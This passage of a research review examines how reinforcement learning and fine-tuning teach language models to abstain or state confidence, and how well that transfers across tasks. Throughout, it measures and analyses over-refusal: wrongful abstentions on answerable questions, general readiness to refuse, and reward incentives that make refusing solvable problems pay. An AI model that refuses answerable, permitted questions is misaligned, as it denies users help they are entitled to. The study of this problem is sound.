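Wei and colleagues used labels like R-Tuning's in reinforcement learning, marking a question as unknown if no sampled answer was right. Any answer to such a question scored −1, even a right one that the model had learned during training.

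Averaged over four datasets, the labels raised the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones from 4.5 to 11.7 points with the two-valued reward, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 with the three-valued one. The pattern was the same on CRAG alone. With the three-valued reward, wrong answers stayed at about 19%, so the loss came from fewer right answers. This fits the researchers' explanation that the labels were out of date, and the penalty on newly learned answers would add to the loss.

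KARL instead labels each question as known or unknown from the model's eight latest responses to it. If at least one is right, the question counts as known, and right answers score +1 while wrong answers and abstentions score −1. Otherwise, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1. The label stays up to date because it depends on the model's current performance, but it is noisy because it rests on only eight samples. If none of the eight is an abstention, a question with an 8% success rate counts as known about half the time. When Gao and colleagues used four samples instead of eight, the share of right answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

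The two methods also differ in which questions they count as known. A question that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of counting as known in Wei and colleagues' procedure, because they sample 256 answers, but about an 8% chance in KARL. Neither label follows Chow's threshold, which depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could match the labels perfectly and still answer questions on which it loses points on average, or decline some on which it would gain.

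Another KARL experiment helps to separate a general shift towards abstaining from more selective learning. Gao and colleagues trained one model on questions that the original Llama answered correctly about 10% of the time, and another on the standard mix, which it answered correctly about 40% of the time. Abstaining is rewarded on many more of the harder questions, so a pure general shift should make the first model much more likely to abstain. But on the same validation questions, the first model abstained 38.6% of the time and the second 40.6%, with almost identical shares of right answers. Each model must therefore have learned something that depends on the question or on its own state.

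Training on very easy questions, which the original model got right about 90% of the time, instead produced a model that abstained on only 0.5% of validation questions and got 51.0% wrong. Few groups in that run rewarded "I don't know", so training did little to reinforce that answer, whether or not the model could recognize questions it couldn't answer.

### Rewording problems that a model says it can solve

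Rewording problems is another way to look for memorizing. Kale (2026), in *Mirage of Mastery*, tested whether GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their abilities consistently when a problem changes only superficially. Each model invented 34 tasks that it judged entirely feasible in each of four areas (science, technology, engineering and medicine), then confirmed in a separate prompt that it could do them.

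Kale produced three altered versions of each task. Another model replaced technical terms with equivalent ones, Google Translate put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. Subject experts removed versions that had become harder. The original model then had to solve each remaining version or mark it as infeasible.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each marked 79% of the altered tasks as infeasible. Mistral Large marked 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale concludes that the models drew confidence from memorized problems and solutions and mistook it for an ability to reason.

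The experiment doesn't establish the cause of this striking instability. Kale infers memorization from the inconsistent verdicts without measuring whether the original tasks or their solutions appeared in the training data. The same result could come from a surface rule, if the original jargon made a task look familiar, or from a prompt that made "infeasible" seem like an acceptable reply. The models judged the original tasks while inventing and confirming them, but judged the altered ones under different instructions. Giving the models the original tasks with the instructions used for the altered ones would show how much of the change came from the prompt.

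Kale's measures also show only whether the verdicts agree, not whether they are right. If a model really couldn't solve an altered task, it was right to mark the task as infeasible, and its earlier confidence was the mistake. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by having the models attempt every version and grading the answers.

At least one of the published figures also appears to be wrong. Mistral Large reportedly marked 96% of altered science tasks as infeasible. It had judged all the originals feasible, so it must have given conflicting verdicts on at least 48% of the possible pairs of versions, but Kale reports 34%.

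The results show that a model's assessment of its own ability can depend on wording that should make little difference. The experiment did not train any of the four models to abstain, so the effect of such training can't be inferred from these results. A similar test on a model trained with an abstention reward would show whether its "I don't know" also depends on such wording.

### Tests that would settle the question

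Researchers have to change what a model knows while keeping the questions the same to tell whether it is following a surface rule or checking its own knowledge. Suppose a model trained to abstain declines 2,000 questions about the populations of small parishes. The researchers choose half of the parishes at random, train the model further on ordinary text that states their populations and contains no questions or refusals, and then ask all 2,000 questions again.

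If the model has memorized which questions it knows or follows a surface rule, it should keep declining both halves at the same rate, whereas a model that checks its own knowledge should start answering the half whose populations it has learned. The untouched half serves as a control, because further training could make the model more willing to answer any question. The researchers would also have to make the model answer every question to confirm that it had learned the new facts and could recall them.

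The new text would also make the parish names more familiar. To find out whether the model checks for a familiar name or for the population itself, the researchers could train it on some other detail, such as the age of the church, for a third group of parishes. A model that checks only for familiar names would then start guessing those parishes' populations, while one that checks whether it knows the population would still say "I don't know".

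The reverse test, removing a fact and seeing whether the model starts to abstain, is harder to interpret. Training a model to stop giving an answer could directly teach it to refuse the question, and that would look the same as a successful self-check.

Researchers could also train two models that know different things with the same abstention reward, then test both on new questions that only one of them can answer. If each model mostly answers the questions it knows and declines the other's, the wording alone can't explain the pattern, because both models read the same words. The two sets of questions would have to match in topic, however. If one model knows more about sports and the other more about geography, each could learn a surface rule to decline questions on its weaker subject.

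Invented facts would avoid that problem. The researchers could make up 2,000 parishes and teach a random half to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy. The known and unknown questions would then look alike on average, and each copy would serve as a control for the other. With 1,000 questions in each half, the researchers could detect a difference in abstention of about five percentage points. They could also measure how precise the self-check is by varying how often each fact appeared in the text.

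An easier test compares different attempts at the same question. Memorised knowledge states and surface rules depend only on the question, so they could make a model abstain on some attempts at random, but not mainly on the attempts that are going badly. Researchers could take the attempts that ended in "I don't know", remove that ending and make the model answer from its working so far. If those answers are wrong more often than the ones the model chose to give to the same question, it has been checking its working.

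This last test would suit math problems and the logic puzzles from Reinforced Hesitation, but not factual questions that a model answers immediately. Gao and colleagues trained their models on such questions without written reasoning and limited replies to 64 tokens. Any self-check therefore had to draw on the model's internal activations, and researchers would have to change the model's knowledge to detect such a check.

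## How far trained self-knowledge carries over to new tasks

If a model has learned to check its own knowledge, it should still recognize its limits when the questions change. If it has instead learned a rule that fits only the training questions, the rule should work less well as new questions become less like them. Researchers have tested this with new problems from the same dataset, new formats and subjects, and questions that a model can't answer for a different reason than in training.

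### New problems and a new format

On new questions of a familiar kind, trained abstention is selective. Mohamadi and colleagues compared two models on competition mathematics, one trained with a penalty of 1 and one trained without a penalty. The model trained with the penalty usually abstained on 154 of the 2,538 validation problems. The other model solved 33.6% of those 154 problems, compared with 88.5% of the whole set. If the penalty had only made the model say "I don't know" more often at random, the two rates would be about the same.

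The team then tried a new format within one subject, medicine. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 short multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA and tested it on MedQA, where each question describes a patient's case. The median test question has 11 words in MedMCQA and 114 in MedQA, and no question appears in both. Every prompt stated the penalty and offered "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Penalty | Threshold | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: right when answering | MedQA: answered | MedQA: right when answering |
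|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

At penalties of 2 and 5, most of the gain in accuracy carried over to MedQA. At a penalty of 1, less than half of it did. The new format made the model trained with that penalty answer more often. It answered 76% of the MedQA questions and 54% of the MedMCQA ones, even though the two sets were about equally hard for the model trained without a penalty.

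The penalty-1 model's choice of which questions to decline carried over better. On the MedQA questions it usually declined, the model trained without a penalty was right 36% of the time. The published figures imply that the model trained without a penalty was right on about 57% of the other MedQA questions. The corresponding figures for MedMCQA are 38% and 62%, so the gap was only slightly smaller on MedQA, at 21 points compared with 24.

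The prompt alone doesn't explain these results, because before penalty training the model abstained on about 6% of MedMCQA questions whether the stated penalty was 1 or 5. The model also can't simply have learned to decline long questions, since it answered more of the longer ones at penalties of 1 and 2. But it could have learned which medical topics it usually gets wrong, and that rule would work on both datasets. The experiment therefore shows that selective abstention transfers, but not that the model checks its own knowledge.

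### Confidence on new datasets

Damani and colleagues tested transfer to tasks that differed more from the training task, using RLCR, the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. A third of the questions kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The model could therefore learn to lower its confidence when the text lacked necessary information.

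They then tested the model on six other datasets. Two contain factual questions without accompanying text (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), two mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), and two multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). For comparison, they trained two kinds of separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Each full classifier was a second 7B model that took the question, the reasoning and the answer as input. The probe used only the activations of the correctness-only model.

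| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: calibration error | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
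| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifiers nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but lost much of their advantage on other tasks. RLCR separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on those tasks as on HotpotQA, with an average AUROC of 0.68. It was also slightly more accurate on them, at 56.2% compared with 53.9% after correctness-only training.

RLCR's calibration transferred less well. Its average error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. On SimpleQA, the model got 12% of questions right with an error of 0.34, which implies an average confidence of about 46%. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right with an error of 0.30, which implies an average confidence of about 61%. Its accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA, but its confidence was only about 15 points higher. The model apparently kept a confidence level that suited HotpotQA and adjusted it too little for easier and harder tasks.

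A model's confidence estimates can also be inconsistent with one another on new tasks. If a model gives several different answers to the same question and only one can be right, its confidence in them should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They exceeded 100% on the other datasets examined, but by less than the totals of the model trained on correctness alone.

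A low calibration error on a single dataset can make a model seem better at judging its own answers than it is. The model trained on correctness alone stated 85–100% confidence in almost every answer. On CommonsenseQA, it was right about 91% of the time, so its calibration error was only 0.09, much better than RLCR's. But its AUROC there was 0.50, which means its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

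The TriviaQA result is the most relevant to unknown questions, because the model has to answer from memory. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.51 before training and 0.57 for both full classifiers. Training mostly on information missing from a text therefore improved the model's judgment about information missing from its memory. On the more obscure facts in SimpleQA, AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.60, and one of the classifiers did equally well.

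A sample answer to a SimpleQA question shows how such a judgment can arise. When the team asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name, noted that this person wasn't a well-known figure in the field, and stated a confidence of 25%. The correctness-only model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. Noticing an unfamiliar name can help even on questions unrelated to the training set.

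On mathematics, RLCR may mostly have taught the model to express information it already had. The correctness-only model's average probability for its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, both higher than the AUROC of RLCR's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the same measure was no better than chance, so RLCR's improvement there needs another explanation.

Transfer was weaker when the team trained on mathematics instead. Across five other datasets, RLCR's AUROC averaged 0.60, compared with 0.52 for correctness-only training. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 on SimpleQA. A version that first learned from written analyses of its solutions averaged 0.66, but its accuracy on the other datasets fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer but put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% and lowered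 AUROC to 0.62. Part of the model's apparent self-knowledge may therefore have come from answers that were easy to recognize as wrong.

The main result holds for more than one model. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an AUROC on the other tasks of 0.65 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.71 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.53 and 0.62 for correctness-only training.

### Why RLCR might transfer better than a classifier

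Damani and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- **Written reasoning.** The model writes about its uncertainty before it states a confidence, which gives it a chance to notice problems.
- **A moving target.** The model's answers improve during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting, and this may produce a more robust skill.
- **A shared network.** The same network produces the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on whatever the network computed while answering.

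They tested only the first directly. When they told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, calibration error on the other tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked the correctness-only model to write one, its error fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The written analysis therefore helps, but most of the improvement remains without it and must come from training with the new reward.

In a further test on HotpotQA, classifiers of three sizes learned to predict whether answers were right. The two smaller sizes did better when given RLCR's written analysis. The 7B classifiers did about equally well with and without it, so a large enough model can judge the solution without the analysis.

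Another experiment bears on the other two explanations, although the researchers designed it as a comparison with earlier methods. They took the finished correctness-only model and trained only its analysis and confidence, not its reasoning or answers. The same network still produced the answers and the confidence, but the reward no longer improved the answers. On the other tasks, its AUROC was 0.57, far below RLCR's 0.68, so sharing a network isn't enough by itself to match RLCR. The result is consistent with a moving target, but the researchers also suspect that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

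### From unanswerable mathematics to unanswerable facts

RLCR's training questions all had a listed answer. Shi and colleagues instead tested whether learning to refuse unsolvable mathematics problems would carry over to unanswerable factual questions. To counter the loss of refusals under correctness-only training, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those problems. Only a right answer earned a point on the other 90%.

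The table gives refusal rates on unanswerable questions without and with the replaced problems.

| Model | UMWP (word problems) | SUM (competition) | SelfAware (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

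The three larger models learned to refuse unanswerable problems, and this carried over to questions outside mathematics. The 1.5B model barely changed on mathematics. It needed more unanswerable problems in training, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30% of the training set.

Most losses in accuracy were small. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The largest was the 1.5B model's 10-point drop on AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems. That model refused almost none of the unanswerable mathematics problems, so its lower score probably didn't come from refusing solvable ones.

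Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% caused larger accuracy losses in some models. Average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% in Llama, but stayed at roughly 50% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, repeated this training scheme with larger, newer models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B also became much better at handling missing information, including on UMWP and SUM. Their scores fell by 5 to 6 points on the simple word problems in GSM8K, a drop similar to that in the earlier models, and by less than 2.5 points on harder mathematics tests.

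### Recognition or readiness to refuse

Shi and colleagues conclude that their models had learned to reason about uncertainty and recognize the limits of their knowledge. The mathematics results support at least part of this conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 85% of GSM8K, so it refused at most 15% of those solvable problems. It was therefore distinguishing between the two sets, but these figures don't show whether it did so by reasoning or by surface cues.

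There is no such comparison for facts. The team tested the models only on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Training could plausibly have produced such a model. All the answerable problems in training were mathematical, so a model could have earned nearly full marks by solving complete mathematics problems and refusing everything else.

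To tell whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions or just refuses more often, researchers need to also ask it answerable factual questions with similar subjects and wording. If refusals rise as much on those as on the unanswerable ones, the model has only become more likely to refuse in general. Researchers should also report refusals and wrong answers separately. On the olympiad problems in the same study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 23% right after the remedy, down from 25%. All of these problems were solvable, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the other 77% the model refused and how many it got wrong.

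Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) include part of this control in *Abstain-R1*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples of reasoning and refusal from many subjects, then trained it with GRPO on competition problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, refusing earned 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and a refusal lost 1.

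| Refusal rate | Before training | Abstain-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, unanswerable | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-Test, answerable | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA, unanswerable | 30.0% | 40.1% |
| Abstain-QA, answerable | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable | 82.3% | 91.4% |

On Abstain-Test, the untrained model refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. After training, it refused unanswerable questions 48 points more often. This is a large improvement in recognizing them, but the test questions come from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples.

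Abstain-QA is a better test of transfer because neither stage of training used it. On it, the gap in refusal rates between unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 15 points to 23. Refusals on answerable questions rose by only 1.5 points, so a greater general readiness to refuse can't explain the whole increase. Some ability to recognize unanswerable questions transferred, but much less than the Abstain-Test results suggest, and the model still answered 60% of the unanswerable questions.

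The SelfAware result again has no comparison with answerable questions. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the setup. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 71% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions in this study, while none of the models used by Shi and colleagues averaged more than about 20% across their three test sets before training. A high refusal rate after training is therefore hard to interpret without the rate before training under the same prompt.

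Refusal depended strongly on the reward and the training problems in two variants of the experiment. When the reward had no deduction for refusing answerable questions, the model refused 82% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test but also 36% of the answerable ones. When reinforcement learning included no unanswerable problems, the model refused only 4% of the unanswerable questions and 0.5% of the answerable ones, even though fine-tuning had already taught it to refuse. It answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1.

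### When abstention doesn't transfer

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *When Silence Is Golden*. They studied questions about who held a position or was in a relationship at a given time, such as who was married to the actor Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The model received a long document with each question and had to reply "No Answer" if no answer fitted the date. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked examples and then trained it with GRPO on TimeQA, which has an easy and a hard version.

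They tested whether abstention carried over to versions of three datasets that don't focus on time. The task in HellaSwag is to find the most plausible continuation of a scene, MMLU consists of exam questions, and SQuAD consists of questions about a supplied passage. The table shows the number of "No Answer" replies before training and after reinforcement learning on the easy version of TimeQA.

| Test | Unanswerable questions | Correct abstentions | Wrongful abstentions |
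|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 240 | 36 → 5 | 267 → 1 |
| MMLU | 240 | 18 → 8 | 103 → 1 |
| SQuAD | 1,531 | 1,266 → 11 | 1,047 → 4 |

After training, the model almost never abstained. On SQuAD, it recognized less than 1% of the unanswerable questions, down from 83%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model overconfident and that the ability to abstain is hard to generalize.

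The last column complicates this conclusion. Before training, the model said "No Answer" to more than a thousand SQuAD questions that had an answer, so its 83% reflected a strong general tendency to abstain. Training removed nearly all of its abstentions, both wrong and correct. Of the 30 that remained across the three tests, 24 were correct. The model had become far too willing to answer, but the counts don't show that it had lost any ability it had to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

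Supervised fine-tuning carried over better in a larger model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the easy version of TimeQA raised the number of unanswerable SQuAD questions on which it correctly abstained from 193 to 1,062. Its wrongful abstentions also rose, from 19 to 330. On HellaSwag, correct abstentions rose from 7 to 33 and wrongful ones from 44 to 134, which looks more like a general increase in refusing.

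### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments on refusing unanswerable questions differ in their models, share of unanswerable training questions, and rewards. All three give a reward of 0 for a wrong answer.

| Study | Model size | Unanswerable share | Right answer | Correct refusal | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1.5B–8B | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Liang and colleagues | 3B | about 30% | 1 | 0.3–1 | −1 |
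| Zhou and colleagues | 1.5B | 12.4% (easy version) | up to 2 | 1 | 0 |

Model size and the share of unanswerable questions explain much of the disagreement, because they affect whether a model learns to abstain in training and so has a skill to carry over to new tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on a set with few unanswerable questions and found that it largely ignored the option to abstain. When Shi and colleagues made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, their 7B and 8B models learned to refuse, but their 1.5B model hardly did.

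Rewards are a less convincing explanation. Zhou and colleagues rewarded a right answer twice as much as a correct abstention, which seems to favor answering. But their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which removes much of the extra reward. When they raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, their model abstained on every question, the opposite of what a bonus for answering should produce. With the same share of unanswerable questions, the 1.5B model in the mathematics experiment refused about 95% of them and still solved 43% of the solvable ones.

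The tasks may explain that difference. To find that a document has no answer for a certain date, the model must read a long text and compare several periods. If a small model can't do this reliably, it can't identify which questions to refuse, and training can only make it more or less likely to answer questions overall. A missing condition in a mathematics problem may be easier to detect. Training a 7B model on TimeQA with reinforcement learning and 30% unanswerable questions would show whether the failure comes from the task or from the small model and the training mix.

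The measures also make the results look further apart than they are. Shi and colleagues report only correct refusals on factual questions, so a model can score better just by refusing more often. Zhou and colleagues emphasize missed abstentions in a model that started out refusing far too much, so a drop in refusals counts as failure. The Abstain-QA figures include both kinds of question and show modest transfer, between the other two results. RLCR avoids part of the problem because AUROC doesn't depend on a model's overall confidence.

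### From unanswerable to unknown questions

A model that refuses problems with missing conditions may still guess at facts it hasn't learned. The rewards in these experiments could encourage such guessing, because an obscure question with a definite answer counts as answerable. The Abstain-R1 reward deducts a point for answering "I don't know" to such a question but nothing for a wrong guess.

However, a model can't always tell whether a question has an answer. Let *s* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, judged by what the model can detect, and let *p* be the model's chance of being right if an answer exists. Under the reward used by Shi and colleagues, refusing earns *s* on average and answering earns (1 − *s*)*p*. Refusing is therefore better when

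*p* < *s*/(1 − *s*).

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should refuse whenever its chance of solving a complete version is below 11%. If 30% are unanswerable, the threshold rises to 43%. At 50%, refusing is at least as good as answering on every such problem. Unanswerable problems can therefore give a model some reason to say "I don't know" when it is making no progress, even on a problem that has a solution.

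The incentive disappears as the model gets better at spotting missing conditions, because it can then refuse those problems and guess at the rest. In Abstain-R1, refusing earns at most *s* − (1 − *s*), where *s* is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable, so the incentive is also absent unless *s* is above 0.5.

These experiments don't show whether the incentive has any effect, because none of them separates refusals on answerable questions the model could answer from refusals on those it couldn't. The search experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a reason to doubt an effect, since adding unanswerable questions to training hardly made the agent with search practice give up more often.

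The evidence that training transfers to questions a model doesn't know the answer to is stronger when the reward depends on whether the model's own answer is right. The medical experiment does this by penalizing errors, and RLCR does it by scoring confidence. In both cases, the model already trains on questions it can get wrong, so it needs to generalize less.

### From "I don't know" to other kinds of self-knowledge

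Learning to refuse doesn't necessarily teach a model to say why it can't answer. Liang and colleagues trained one version of their model without the initial fine-tuning. It refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test but correctly named the problem in only about one refusal in eight (8.5% of all cases). The model trained with the full method refused at a similar rate and explained about four out of five refusals correctly. Both runs used the same reward for good explanations, so the difference came from the worked examples in the initial fine-tuning.

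Tong and colleagues observed a similar order of learning. They rewarded models most for asking for the missing information, less for giving an answer conditional on it, and least for a plain refusal. Refusals appeared quickly during training, while the two more useful replies became common only gradually. Evidently, a model can learn that something is wrong with a question before it learns to identify what information is missing, or it can learn to refuse from cues that don't show what is missing.

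Some evidence suggests that training a model to abstain can also improve how it states confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At test time, they told it never to abstain and measured its confidence in its answers. On the six other tasks, its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.54 before training and 0.50 after correctness-only training. Its calibration error was 0.35, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after correctness-only training.

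The abstention reward never scored stated confidence, so learning when to say "I don't know" apparently also helped the model state its confidence more accurately on other subjects. The improvement was small, however, and training directly on confidence worked much better (RLCR's AUROC was 0.68). Part of the difference from the correctness-only model may also reflect a change in how the model used numbers. The correctness-only model claimed near-certainty almost every time, so any training that preserved some variation in confidence could have raised the AUROC.

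Stated confidence is also closely related to abstention, since both depend on how likely an answer is to be right. A more distant test would be to have a model predict its own answers or detect an injected concept. Ackerman's experiments suggest that such abilities can be separate from knowing which questions to answer. Testing the same model on those tasks before and after training with an abstention reward would show whether learning to say "I don't know" also improves other kinds of self-knowledge.
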